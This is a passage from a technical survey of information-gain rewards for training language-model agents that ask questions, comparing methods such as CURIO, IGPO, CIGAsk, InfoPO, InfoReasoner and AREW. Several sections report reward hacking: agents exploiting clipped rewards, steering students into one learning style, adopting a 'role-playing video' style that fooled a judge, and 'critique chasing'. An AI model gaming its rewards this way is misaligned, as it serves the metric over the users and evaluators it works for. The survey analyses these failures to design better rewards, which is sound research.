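Training programs often adjust rewards to keep learning stable, and some common adjustments stop the gains from telescoping.

The simplest method is to count only gains and set losses to zero. When the two mechanics contradicted each other, the log-probability changes of +0.68 and −0.68 bits cancelled out. Without the loss, the agent earns 0.68 bits for a conversation that left its belief unchanged, and it could earn more by moving its belief back and forth. Ng, Harada and Russell described a similar failure with a simulated bicycle. The designers rewarded the learning program for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it learned to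 ride in circles.

Clipping, which limits the size of each reward, can have the same effect. Suppose a program limits rewards to between −1 and +1 bit, and the probability of the truth changes as follows:

| Probability of the truth | Actual gain (bits) | Clipped gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% to 10% | −3 | −1 |
| 10% to 20% | +1 | +1 |
| 20% to 40% | +1 | +1 |
| 40% to 80% | +1 | +1 |
| Total | 0 | +2 |

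The agent earns 2 bits for becoming badly mistaken in one step and recovering in three. Clipping also favours slow questioning. With eight objects, the question "Which of these is it?" would earn 1 bit instead of 3, while three yes/no questions that each halve the list would still earn 3 bits in total.

Normalising the rewards separately at each turn is less obviously harmful. For example, a program could treat the gains from all the first questions as GRPO treats final scores, then do the same with the gains from all the second questions. Suppose a group has four conversations about the coins and hints, and each question earns its average gain:

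| Questions | Gains (bits) | Normalised turn by turn | Sum of the normalised gains | Normalised total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin, then coin | 0 and 1.00 | −1.7 and +1.7 | 0.0 | +1.7 |
| Hint, then hint | 0.28 and 0.18 | +0.6 and −0.3 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| Hint, then coin (two conversations) | 0.28 and 0 | +0.6 and −0.7 | −0.1 | −0.8 |

The pair of coins provides more than twice as much information as the pair of hints, but its sum is lower after normalising turn by turn. The first coin's small disadvantage counts as much as the second coin's large advantage, because each turn's gains are divided by that turn's standard deviation. Crediting the first question with later rewards no longer helps, since normalising has already distorted them. Adding up each conversation's gains first and then normalising the totals gives the right order.

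Feng and colleagues convert their Shapley values to a scale from 0 to 10, so the credits no longer add up to the value of the dialogue.

### CURIO: a reward for getting to know the user

*Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests rewards of this kind in conversations where the target is the user's type, such as how a student prefers to learn. Its method, CURIO, gives a reward at each turn in addition to the usual score for the whole conversation.

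Training involves four language models. One is the agent, another plays the user, and a third scores the finished conversation. The fourth, the user model, reads the conversation after each of the user's replies and assigns a probability to every possible type. The agent's extra reward depends on how these probabilities change.

Wan and colleagues compared several versions of the reward. Some use the probability of the user's true type, which is known because the program created the user. Others use only the entropy, so they measure the user model's certainty but not its accuracy. The reward can also be for improvement, meaning the change in the score since the previous turn, or for level, meaning the score itself. Only rewards for improvement have the form of potential-based shaping, so rewards for level can change which policy is best.

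A small example shows why. Suppose there are two types of user, and the user model starts by giving the true type a probability of 0.5:

| Conversation | Total reward for improvement | Total reward for level |
|---|---|---|
| Five turns, and the first reveals the type | 0.5 | 5 |
| Five turns, and the last reveals the type | 0.5 | 3 |
| Ten turns, and the first reveals the type | 0.5 | 10 |

Rewarding the agent at each turn for how well it knows the type usefully encourages it to learn the type early. However, the agent then also collects reward for every extra turn, even if there is nothing left to achieve. If the reward is instead for improvement in that knowledge, the agent receives reward for the discovery only once.

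In the first of the two tasks, the agent acts as a health adviser. It asks about the user's circumstances and preferences over several turns, then recommends an exercise strategy. The recommendation succeeds if it matches the strategy the program assigned to the user's profile.

| Training | Successful recommendations |
|---|---|
| Imitation of example conversations | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward only at the end | 68.5% |
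| The same with CURIO's extra reward (best version) | 87.5% |

The agent trained with only the final reward did noticeably worse with new users than with those from its training. Wan and colleagues suggest that it had memorised links between superficial details about users and the strategies that suited them. The agents trained with CURIO handled new users better, which they attribute to questions that distinguish between types of user.

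This task suits the method especially well because the agent's job is almost entirely to identify the user's type. In the second task, an agent teaches a topic to a student who has a preferred learning style, such as stories or hands-on activities. Adapting to the student is only part of good teaching, so Google's Gemini model judged which conversation in each pair was better adapted to the student and which was better overall.

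Every reward based on the true type made the teaching significantly more personal. Most of the extra rewards lowered the overall quality of the conversation, though rewards for improvement generally lowered it less than the others. The exception was the reward for improvement in the logarithm of the true type's probability, which is the log-probability gain from the example with the mechanics. Gemini rated the quality of conversations under this reward significantly higher than under any other version or with no extra reward.

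With the rewards based on entropy, the agent taught one type of student very well and the other badly. In one conversation the student asked for stories, but the agent insisted on hands-on activities. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior". The agent had apparently learned to make every conversation look as if it involved the same type of student, which made the user model more certain.

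Entropy falls when the user model becomes surer of the wrong type, as it does after a misleading answer from a mechanic. Using entropy reduction as the reward therefore rewards the mistake, whereas log-probability gain penalises it. A telescoping sum stops the agent from earning more by going back and forth, but it wouldn't prevent this failure because the final score may itself be wrong.

The agent trained without any extra reward also exploited a weakness in one experiment, where the model that scored the finished lessons didn't take the student's type into account. The agent adopted a style it called "role-playing video", which was not one of the students' real preferences but earned high scores with every student.

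The two tasks provide good evidence that a reward for improvement can teach an agent to learn about its users. But both use simulated users, and neither compares users whose traits matter separately with users whose traits matter only in combination. The results therefore don't show how well CURIO rewards an agent for learning the first of two complements.

### Traders who wait

Chen and Waggoner analysed what happens when people each earn the gain from their own contribution. They studied prediction markets, where traders take turns revising a public forecast of an event. Once the outcome is known, the market pays each trader the score of their new forecast minus the score of the one it replaced. The intermediate scores cancel, so the total payout is the final score minus the initial score. If the score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, each payment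 equals the log-probability gain.

Suppose two coins each land heads 60% of the time, and the market forecasts whether they landed on different sides. The starting forecast is 48%. Alice knows the first coin and Bob knows the second. Alice trades first, then Bob, then Alice again. By herself, Alice can move the forecast only to 40% if her coin is heads or 60% if it is tails. These are the average payments in bits:

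| What Alice does at first | Alice's first payment | Bob's payment | Alice's second payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports what she believes | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0 |
| Leaves the forecast at 48% | 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

If Alice reports honestly, Bob can infer her coin from the forecast, combine it with his own and collect almost the whole reward. If she waits, Bob knows only his own coin. He reports what he can because he won't have another turn, and Alice then completes the forecast.

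Chen and Waggoner proved that if the traders' facts are strong complements, and every additional fact makes the others strictly more valuable, all traders delay revealing what they know for as long as possible in every equilibrium where they act rationally at each turn. If the facts are strong substitutes in the same strict sense, the traders rush to reveal them, because each fact loses value once others are revealed. Similar reasoning applies to machine-learning contests that pay entrants for improving a shared model, and to question-and-answer forums where people can read earlier answers before posting their own.

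The theorem also assumes that traders can work out what the others know from their forecasts. Exactly fair coins would violate this assumption. A trader who knows only one of the coins would still forecast 50%, so neither trader's forecast would reveal anything, and the market would never reach the answer.

In the example, Alice waits because she and Bob compete for payments that always add up to 1 bit, so whatever she leaves for Bob comes out of her own share. Shapley values would remove this reason to wait by giving each of them half a bit regardless of who spoke first, but calculating them would require knowing what the forecast would have been without each trader.

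A single agent that asks about both coins has no rival, so it collects both the small reward and the large one whichever coin it asks about first. It gains nothing by delaying, and delay reduces its total reward if later rewards count for less. The market result therefore doesn't apply to an agent whose questions earn credit for all later gains.

The result is more relevant when each question earns only its own gain. The turns are then rewarded much as Alice and Bob are, with almost nothing for the turn that supplies the first half of a pair and almost everything for the turn that completes it. But Alice already knows her coin and chooses to conceal it, and she eventually trades, whereas the agent learns to ask about something else and may never ask about either coin.

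The comparison fits best when each agent in a team earns a reward for its own questions. If one agent could ask for the coded message and another for the key, each would earn more by letting the other ask first.

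## How information gain is measured when training language models

Researchers training a language model need a way to measure its beliefs, because the model doesn't publish forecasts as traders in a prediction market do. The market can pay traders for each change in forecast because the forecasts are public.

The usual method is to measure the probability the model gives to a text the program already has, such as the right answer. The program appends this text to the conversation and reads the probability the model gives to each token (word fragment), without having the model generate anything. Researchers call this teacher forcing. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the whole text. In the financial table, if the model gave the figure 73,260 a probability of 0.4 before asking about the period and 0.9 after the reply, the log-probability gain would be log₂(0.9 /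 0.4) = 1.17 bits.

Training methods differ in which text they test, which model provides the probabilities, and what they compare the result with.

### IGPO: the probability of the right answer

Wang and colleagues designed their method, IGPO, for agents that answer factual questions by searching the web. It needs the right answer to every training question. After each search, the program calculates p, the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's L tokens, and rewards the change:

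p = (P₁ × P₂ × … × P_L)^(1/L)

r_t = p_t − p_{t−1}

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, their product is 0.36 and their geometric mean, p, is 0.71. Using the mean prevents long answers from scoring low just because they are long. The final turn instead gets an outcome reward, which measures how many words the agent's answer shares with the right one.

The method needs no separate reward model, human labels for each step or repeated simulations. *A²TGPO* (2026), which builds on IGPO, reports that the calculation adds one pass of the model over the answer per turn.

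A search that lowers the probability of the right answer gets a negative reward, so the agent isn't rewarded for becoming more confident in a wrong answer. It may still be rewarded for finding a page that raises the right answer's probability for a poor reason, for example by repeating the right name in an unrelated story.

The reward is measured in probability rather than bits, so early progress on a hard question earns little. A rise from 1% to 2% earns 0.01, the same as a rise from 50% to 51%, although the first is a log-probability gain of 1 bit and the second of 0.03 bits. The reward is also smaller for longer answers. If one token goes from 50% to certainty, a one-token answer earns 0.5, but a six-token answer whose other tokens were already certain earns only 0.11.

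IGPO normalises all the rewards in a group together, then credits each turn with its own reward and all later ones, so the first of two searches that only help together can earn credit. Normalising subtracts the group's average reward from each turn's reward and divides by the standard deviation, which penalises extra turns when the average is positive. With an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, a search that changes nothing receives −0.5. If most answers in a group break the required format and receive a penalty, the average can be negative, and the same search then receives a positive score.

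With the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B, IGPO scored an average of 58.7 on seven sets of questions, compared with 53.9 for the best earlier search agent. Wang and colleagues also trained with each reward separately. Three of the seven sets mostly need one document per question, and the other four need several. The table gives the average score for each type:

| Reward | 3B model, one document | 3B model, several documents | 7B model, one document | 7B model, several documents |
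|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 40.5 | 26.2 | 55.6 | 49.2 |
| Information only | 38.0 | 31.7 | 53.2 | 52.6 |
| Both | 52.4 | 44.0 | 59.8 | 57.9 |

Combining the information reward with the outcome reward worked best. Alone, the information reward did worse than the outcome reward on questions that need one document and better on questions that need several. These results held across all seven question sets and both model sizes.

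Other papers use the same quantity differently. *CIGPO* adapts it to agents that read supplied evidence over several turns. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the rise in the answer's likelihood to decide which partly finished searches to continue during training. This saves effort on unpromising searches, but it could also drop a search that has found the first of two complementary facts, because the likelihood hasn't risen yet.

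### The likelihood of everything the user wants

Deng and colleagues use a longer text as their target, the customer's whole request in τ-Bench. In this benchmark, an agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline. One customer, for example, wants to exchange black sneakers in size 6 for gray leather ones in size 10 and pay with a particular gift card.

They train a separate small model, the clarifier, to write questions for the agent. After each tool call, the clarifier either writes one question or writes nothing. Its reward is:

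r = (1/L) × [log P(request | history, question, reply) − log P(request | history)]

The clarifier earns 0 if it writes nothing. The model being trained also provides the probabilities. At each point, the clarifier writes several possible questions, the user simulator answers each, and the training algorithm compares the questions' rewards. There is no outcome reward, and a question earns no credit for what the agent learns later.

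In the sneakers example, the average log probability of the request started at −3.26 nats per token (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms, equal to 1.44 bits). Asking the customer to confirm the exchange lowered it to −3.32, for a reward of −0.05. Asking how the customer wanted to pay raised it to −2.62, for a reward of +0.65. The customer's reply to the second question also restated details of the sneakers, so the gift card may not account for the whole rise.

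As with IGPO, a misleading reply lowers the reward. But the size of the change depends on how hard the tokens are to predict, not on how much they matter. A gift card number contains many unpredictable digits, so learning it can raise the reward more than learning a shoe size, even though the wrong size would also make the exchange fail.

The researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter clarifier on conversations from the shop and tested it with five agents on new shop tasks and on airline tasks. The average success rate rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, and all five agents improved. For the agent Qwen3-8B, they also compared other ways of training the clarifier:

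| Clarifier | Success rate | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4% | 0 |
| Untrained | 14.9% | 4.2 |
| Trained on a language model's ratings of its questions | 13.2% | 2.9 |
| Trained only on the likelihood after the reply | 12.8% | 2.4 |
| Trained on the change in likelihood | 17.8% | 1.3 |

With the best clarifier, the agent succeeded in about two more of the 115 shop tasks and one or two more of the 50 airline tasks than with none. The gain could not have been much larger, because the same agent succeeded in only 18% of tasks when the customer stated the full request at the start. The agreement among the five agents is therefore better evidence than this table.

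Subtracting the likelihood before the question can affect training only through the score for writing nothing. That likelihood is the same for every question written at the same point, and normalising within the group removes any constant. The low success rate in the fourth row appears to show that the subtraction is essential, but it probably comes from how that version scored writing nothing, or from chance.

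### CIGAsk: the same conversation with the reply removed

Li and colleagues also need the right answer for CIGAsk, but they use a frozen reference model to score it. The frozen model reads the conversation twice, once with the user's latest reply and once without it:

r = log P_ref(answer | conversation with the reply) − log P_ref(answer | conversation without the reply)

CIGAsk keeps the agent's question in both versions it compares, so it credits only the user's reply. This matters for questions such as "Do you mean the end of 2019?", which could make the 2019 figure more likely before the user replies. IGPO compares consecutive turns, so it would credit the agent for its own suggestion. Because CIGAsk's rewards leave out the effect of the questions, they don't telescope exactly.

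The program limits each gain to between −0.5 and 2.0 nats and multiplies it by 0.3. A misleading reply earns a negative reward, but the lower limit caps the penalty for a large mistake, so an agent could earn a net reward by making one and then correcting it. With at most three questions per conversation, it has few chances to do so.

An information reward can't teach a model to ask if the model never asks. This was a practical problem, because the model asked no questions at all after its initial training on about 1,300 example conversations. Li and colleagues therefore add a bonus, which requires a label showing whether each request is ambiguous:

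| Request | Agent asks | Agent answers at once |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

They then trained 7-billion-parameter models with and without each part. All versions kept the outcome reward. The scores measure word overlap with the right answer on the financial questions, from 0 to 1:

| Information reward | Bonus | Overall score | Score after asking | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
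|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Yes | No | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| No | Yes | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| No | No | 0.683 | 0.657 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The bonus mainly taught the model when to ask, and the information reward improved its score after asking. In a smaller 3-billion-parameter model with the bonus but no information reward, the score after asking fell almost to zero. The scores after asking aren't perfectly comparable because each version asked about different requests, and each result comes from a single training run.

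With the full method, the model still asks many needless questions. About 16% of requests in the dataset are ambiguous. If the test set has the same share, about three in five of the conversations where the model asked a question began with a clear request.

### Frozen and moving reference models

IGPO and the clarifier both use a moving reference model: the model being trained also provides the probabilities used to calculate its reward. The programs treat these probabilities as fixed during each update, but they change as training continues. Suppose the model learns to guess the most common year, so that its probability for the right answer before asking rises from 50% to 80%. The reward for a reply that settles the year would then fall from 1 bit to 0.32 bits, even though the question and reply are the same.

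Li and colleagues tested the difference by replacing the frozen model in CIGAsk with the current one:

| Model that provides the probabilities | Overall score | Score after asking | Asks when ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3% |
| Current | 0.607 | 0.359 | 23.3% |

With the moving model, CIGAsk did worse than it had with no information reward (0.744). The average training reward also rose only from 0.47 to 0.53, compared with 0.62 to 0.78 for the frozen model.

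But a moving model doesn't always ruin training, since IGPO and the clarifier both improved their agents with one. Deng and colleagues choose one deliberately because, they argue, a clarifier should learn to reduce its own uncertainty, so its own probabilities are the right ones to use.

A frozen model has the opposite weakness. It never learns to interpret replies better, so it will keep undervaluing replies that only the trained agent can use. But it can reward a good question before the agent has learned to use the answer, which would help with the information self-locking that Zou and colleagues found.

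Li and colleagues' experiment is the only direct comparison among these methods. It used one run of each version on one dataset, so it shows that using a model that changes during training can do serious harm, but not how often it does.

### InfoPO: replies that change the next message

Kong and colleagues avoid the need for a known answer by rewarding a reply for changing what the agent writes next. Their method, InfoPO, takes the agent's actual next message and compares its probability given the reply with its probability if the reply had been "No information found.":

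r = (1/L) × [log P(next message | history, reply) − log P(next message | history, placeholder)]

Suppose an agent asks a traveller where they are leaving from, the traveller says Lyon, and the agent searches for flights from Lyon. The agent would have been very unlikely to make that search without the reply, so the question earns a large reward.

The agent can earn just as much reward by acting on a misunderstanding. If it misreads "I can't leave on Monday" and searches for Monday flights, it is still rewarded because the reply made that search more likely. Apart from the division by length, the reward averaged over the agent's possible next messages is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its behaviour with and without the reply. The reward therefore has the same weakness as the divergence in the mechanics example, where every change counted as a gain.

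Kong and colleagues prove that the average reward equals the mutual information between the reply and the next message. However, their proof compares the agent's behaviour after the actual reply with its average behaviour over all possible replies, while the program compares it with the agent's behaviour after the placeholder "No information found." The program's average reward therefore also includes how much the agent's behaviour after the placeholder differs from its average behaviour. For example, a user who always answers "OK" provides no information, but the question can still receive a reward if the agent acts differently after "OK" than after the placeholder.

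The researchers tried four placeholders, including random tokens, and the average reward changed by less than 7%. The placeholder's exact wording therefore makes little difference, but the test doesn't show how large the extra amount is.

They also prove that an agent needs a minimum amount of this reward to identify the user's goal reliably, but an agent can collect that much and still choose the wrong goal.

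To keep the agent on course, InfoPO adds an outcome reward and gives the information reward a weight that depends on s, the standard deviation of the final scores in a group:

weight = β / (1 + e^(s/T))

On UserGym, a set of eight simulated tasks such as travel planning, both β and T are 0.5. If all five conversations in a group get the same score, the weight is 0.25. If two succeed and three fail, s is 0.49 and the weight falls to 0.14.

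This gives the agent a signal in groups where the outcome reward provides none, but it also leaves the information reward unchecked there. Early in training, such groups made up 31% to 38% of all groups on two benchmarks and 76% on the hardest, τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-Bench.

The researchers averaged 13 scores from three benchmarks. The scores have different scales, so only the comparisons within a column are meaningful:

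| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.267 | 0.326 |
| Information reward only | 0.312 | 0.319 |
| Best competing training method | 0.410 | 0.416 |
| Both rewards, fixed weight | 0.400 | 0.425 |
| Both rewards, changing weight (InfoPO) | 0.455 | 0.481 |

When trained on the information reward alone, the smaller model did no better than it did untrained. With a fixed weight, the combined reward did about as well as the best competitor, so InfoPO's advantage depends on the changing weight. No run removed only the information reward, and the competing methods differ from InfoPO in other ways, so the table doesn't isolate that reward's contribution.

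Kong and colleagues also checked which turns received the highest rewards. Of the top 10% of turns, 58.8% were questions about a specific detail relevant to the task and 12.4% were generic open questions. On τ²-Bench, sensible actions received an average reward of 0.380, compared with 0.017 for meaningless ones such as repeated or invalid tool calls. These checks suggest that the reward favours relevant questions, but they don't test whether the agent drew the right conclusion from the replies.

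### InfoReasoner: answers with the same meaning

A program can also measure uncertainty by having the agent answer the same question many times and checking whether the answers agree. Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026) develop this idea for search agents with a method called InfoReasoner, described in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*.

The program samples 12 answers without search results and 12 with them. A second model groups answers that imply each other, so "Einstein" and "He is Albert Einstein" count as one meaning. The program calculates entropy from the probabilities of the groups, and the information gain is how much the entropy falls when search results are added.

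This version can be calculated without the right answer. But like other rewards based on entropy, it can reward an agent for becoming "confidently wrong", as Hu and colleagues acknowledge.

They therefore use it only in their theory. For training, they reward the rise in the log probability of the right meaning:

r = log P(right meaning | question and search results) − log P(right meaning | question alone)

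This penalises misleading pages, but it again requires the right answer. It also needs a minimum value when none of the 12 answers has the right meaning, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

The program measures each search's gain against the question alone, not against the previous turn. It averages the gains over all searches, multiplies the average by 0.6, and adds 1 if the final answer is exactly right. GRPO then applies this total to the whole conversation, so the reward doesn't distinguish searches that helped from those that didn't.

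The 3-billion-parameter version answered 34.6% of questions correctly on average across the same seven sets of questions that Wang and colleagues used. The researchers also varied the weight of the information reward:

| Weight | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.9% | 32.7% | 31.5% | 34.6% | 30.4% | 32.0% |

Every positive weight gave better results than a weight of zero, which is fair evidence that the information reward helps. But the results go up and down with no clear pattern, so part of the 4.7-point improvement at 0.6 may come from a lucky choice of weight.

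### Counting clinical facts

In *Aligning Medical Conversational AI through Online Reinforcement Learning with Information-Theoretic Rewards*, Verma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) count facts instead of measuring a belief. Their agent interviews a simulated patient to write a history of the present illness. For each training case, the researchers extracted a list of about 10 to 15 clinical items, such as symptoms and earlier illnesses, from the patient's record in advance.

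Each item the patient hasn't yet revealed counts as 1 bit of uncertainty. For every item, the program estimates the probability p that the agent's question will reveal it, using the similarity between the question and the item, matching keywords and a rating from GPT-4o-mini. The gain is:

gain = Σ [1 − H(p)]

H(p) is the entropy of a yes/no event with probability p. The program weights some categories of items more heavily than others. It also adds 0.3 times a quality rating from GPT-4o-mini, based on whether the question is clinically relevant, specific and likely to engage the patient.

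The printed formula has a serious flaw. Its entropy measures uncertainty about whether the patient will reveal an item, not about what is wrong with the patient, and it is the same for a probability of 5% as for 95%, the limits the program sets. With 12 items left, a question that is 95% likely to reveal each one scores 8.6 bits, and so does a question that is only 5% likely to reveal each one. A question with an even chance of revealing each item scores 0. If the training code follows the formula, only the quality rating distinguishes the best questions from the useless ones.

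The trained models still improved. The F1 score for their written histories, which measures how correct and complete the statements are, rose from 0.368 to 0.408 for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and from 0.367 to 0.384 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Both models also improved on longer records from a different source. Verma and colleagues didn't train a version without the information reward, so the quality ratings could account for the whole improvement.

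### The three hard cases

The next table shows how each reward treats facts that interact by applying its formula to the two coins, the same bit told twice, and the two mechanics who disagree when the pump is at fault. The values hold if the model updates by Bayes' rule, every answer is one token long, and each reply is scored together with the earlier ones. For InfoPO, the agent must also state its current best guess after each reply, and the table gives the average reward over those guesses.

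| Reward for the two replies | Two coins | Same bit, told twice | Two mechanics who disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGPO, including later gains (probability) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0 | 0 and −0.3 |
| τ-Bench clarifier (bits) | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | +0.68 and −0.68 |
| CIGAsk, before the 0.3 weight (bits) | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | +0.68 and −0.68 |
| InfoPO (bits) | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | +0.28 and +0.32 |
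| InfoReasoner, before averaging (bits) | 0 and 1 | 1 and 1 | +0.68 and 0 |
| Counted items | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

These values are calculated rather than measured, and they leave out normalisation and the outcome rewards. IGPO is the only belief-based method whose information reward credits the first coin. In CIGAsk and InfoPO, the first coin can still earn credit because the outcome reward applies to every turn. InfoReasoner gives both questions the same credit because it rewards the conversation as a whole. The clarifier has neither an outcome reward nor a reward for the whole conversation, so with a target like this one it would get no credit for asking about the first coin.

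Such targets may be rare for the clarifier, however, because its target is the customer's whole request. Each detail makes its own part of the text more likely, just as the day and the place of a meeting are worth 1 bit each when the target is both. A traveller's budget therefore earns a reward even if it matters only on certain dates. But a detail that has no effect on the task also earns a reward. Counting clinical items has the same advantage and drawback.

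InfoPO can also reward a fact that provides no information about the target yet. In the warehouse example, the manager's answer provides no information about whether the order will ship today. But if the agent then asks about the warehouse the manager named, the answer has changed the agent's next message, so InfoPO rewards it. This works only if the agent already follows up on such answers. It doesn't help with the coins, because the agent should ask about the second coin whichever way the first one landed.

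Repeated facts are a problem mainly for InfoReasoner, which measures the gain from each search against a baseline of no evidence. Finding the same document twice therefore earns the full gain twice. Averaging the gains stops the total from growing, but repeating a successful search keeps the average up, while a new search that finds nothing lowers it.

When the mechanics disagree, InfoPO rewards both answers, even though the agent ends with the same belief it started with. The count also rewards both. That makes sense for a medical record, where a doctor would want to see both findings, but it would make less sense for an agent that has to choose one treatment.

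### Measurements of dependence between facts

Of these papers, only the one by Hu and colleagues measures complements directly. Their example question is in which city the band behind the album *Love Bites* formed. One document names the band, Buzzcocks, and another gives the city where Buzzcocks formed. The second document alone produced a larger information gain than the first alone, and the two together produced more than the sum of their separate gains.

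The researchers present this result as support for their reward, but it covers only one question and wasn't part of a training experiment. It shows that a language model's probabilities can reveal complements, but not that an agent trained with the reward learns to look for them.

The closest measurement for repeated facts is the pair of questions about the sneakers, where the needless confirmation scored −0.05. None of the papers includes a measurement of facts that cancel one another.

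Training results on questions that need several documents offer indirect evidence. Adding IGPO's information reward to the outcome reward raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 8.8 points on these questions and by 4.1 on questions that need one document. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the gains were 17.8 and 11.9 points. InfoReasoner's reward raised scores by roughly 4.6 points on each type.

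This fits the idea that crediting early searches with later gains helps an agent find facts that are useful together. But questions that need several documents also take more searches, so any reward for individual turns has more chances to help. The two methods also used different search tools and scores. A clearer test would train the same agent on two sets of tasks with the same number of missing facts, where the facts are useful separately in one set and only together in the other.

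## How training on these rewards can fail

Most of the methods above calculate the reward from the trained model's own probabilities, so a good question earns little if the model can't use the answer.

### An agent that can't use the answers

Zou and colleagues call the resulting trap information self-locking. They study it by measuring how well an agent chooses questions separately from how well it updates its belief.

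In one of their tasks, the agent has to work out how much a user cares about each of several film features. It knows every film's score on every feature. In each turn it picks two films and a few features, and the user says which film is better on those features alone. A question counts as informative if each film is ahead on at least one of the chosen features, because the agent can predict the answer when one film is ahead on all of them. The researchers measure updating by how much closer the agent's estimate of the user's tastes moves to the truth.

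In the diagnosis task, a question scores one point for each new clinical fact it reveals. The measure of updating is how far the correct diagnosis pulls ahead of the strongest alternative.

Outcome rewards raised the agent's scores on both tasks but didn't make its questions more informative, and its updating improved only a little. The trained agent also relied less on the patient. Replacing every reply with "Unknown" lowered its score by 5.5 points, compared with 10.75 before training. It also stuck more closely to its first judgement, with a measure of this rising from 78.7 to 92.8.

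When an agent updates only weakly on replies, the value of a good question is harder to detect. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, and one question would settle which is right. An agent that always uses the reply is right 100% of the time after that question and 50% of the time after a useless one. An agent that uses the reply only one time in ten, and otherwise guesses, is right 55% of the time after the good question. The training algorithm then has to detect a difference of 5 points instead of 50, which takes roughly 200 times as many conversations.

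Zou and colleagues prove that when an agent asks poor questions and updates weakly, each weakness limits how fast outcome rewards can improve the other. They define the quality of the agent's questions as how much a perfect Bayesian's probability of the truth would rise after reading the replies. They define its updating skill as the sum of all the rises in the agent's own probability of the truth. When both are low, the questions can improve in each training step only in proportion to the updating skill, and the updating skill only in proportion to the current levels of both.

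An agent that starts near zero therefore improves slowly at first. If each step could improve the agent by at most 1% of its current level, a twentyfold improvement would take at least 300 steps, but the researchers' PPO runs lasted 200.

The theorem gives a minimum time to escape, so it doesn't rule out escape. It also holds only if harmful changes of belief are equally likely whatever the agent asks, which may not be true if some questions bring confusing replies. Because the measure of updating counts only increases in belief, an agent whose belief swings up and down would seem skilled.

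### Marking each turn

The remedy, AREW, gives each turn a simple mark. In the diagnosis task, a question gets +1 if the patient's reply contains information and the agent hasn't asked the question before, and −1 otherwise. AREW marks updates separately. In the basic version, an update gets +1 if the agent's stated confidence in the right answer rises and −1 if it falls.

The marks change only the advantage, which sets how strongly training encourages each turn, and not the outcome reward. Turns marked +1 split a bonus of λ equally, and turns marked −1 split a penalty of the same size. For example, a failed conversation might have an advantage of −0.82, three useful questions and one repeated question. If λ is 0.6, each useful question ends up with an advantage of −0.62 and the repeated one with −1.42. Training still discourages the useful questions, but much less than the repeated one. If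 every turn has the same mark, the advantages don't change.

Zou and colleagues tested this on seven datasets with two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table compares PPO with and without both sets of marks. The scores are success rates, except in the two tasks that use all the features, where they measure how much closer the agent's estimate came to the user's tastes.

| Task | Qwen, outcome only | Qwen, with marks | Llama, outcome only | Llama, with marks |
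|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, two features per question | 24.0 | 49.3 | 27.3 | 54.7 |
| Preferences, three features per question | 18.3 | 80.3 | 11.0 | 77.7 |
| Preferences, all six features | 32.0 | 44.5 | 6.0 | 54.7 |
| Preferences, all eight features | 30.5 | 47.9 | 55.2 | 61.3 |
| Diagnosis | 50.5 | 61.3 | 63.5 | 70.8 |
| Troubleshooting, easy | 37.3 | 41.0 | 24.3 | 44.3 |
| Troubleshooting, hard | 21.3 | 42.3 | 31.0 | 49.0 |

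Marking only the questions also beat plain PPO in every case, though once by just 0.4 points. Marking the updates as well improved results further in 11 of 14 cases. For Qwen on the task with three features, most of the gain came from marking the updates, and marking the questions alone gave a score of 32.0.

The improvement on diagnosis is less certain than it looks in the table. Training on outcomes alone gave a score of 50.5 here, but the agent in the "Unknown" experiment scored 61.0 when the patient answered normally. That 10.5-point difference is about as large as Qwen's whole gain from the marks.

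The researchers also reversed some of the marks at random:

| Share of marks reversed | None | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | No marks used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, three features | 80.3 | 40.0 | 65.0 | 31.3 | 22.3 | 30.3 | 18.3 |
| Troubleshooting, hard | 36.0 | 30.3 | 29.0 | 27.6 | 30.6 | 23.3 | 21.3 |

They conclude that the method tolerates errors. But reversing half the marks makes them pure noise, and the agent on the preference task still scored 12 points more with these marks than without marks. Either random marks help, perhaps by making the agent try more varied questions, or scores on this task vary by 12 points by chance. Chance variation of that size could explain several of the smaller gains in the first table, but not the gain of 62 points.

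A simpler method would add the marks directly to the reward. An agent could then increase its reward by collecting marks, for example by asking a patient about one irrelevant new fact after another. Zou and colleagues call this "critique chasing", and when they corrupted the marks, they found this method more vulnerable than AREW. In AREW, the bonuses and penalties in a conversation always sum to zero, so another useful question only divides the same bonus into smaller parts.

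### A mark for the first coin

Marking each question handles complementary facts better than most information rewards do. Suppose again that the target is whether two coins differ. The answer about the first coin gives zero bits about the target, but it is a new fact, so the question gets +1. The warehouse manager's answer would also get +1.

The +1 reward is easy to earn because it ignores relevance. A question about the patient's shoe size would earn it, and so would one that yields only a hundredth of a bit of information. In the troubleshooting task, a "yes" answer earns +1 and a "no" earns 0, even though a "no" can rule out just as many faults.

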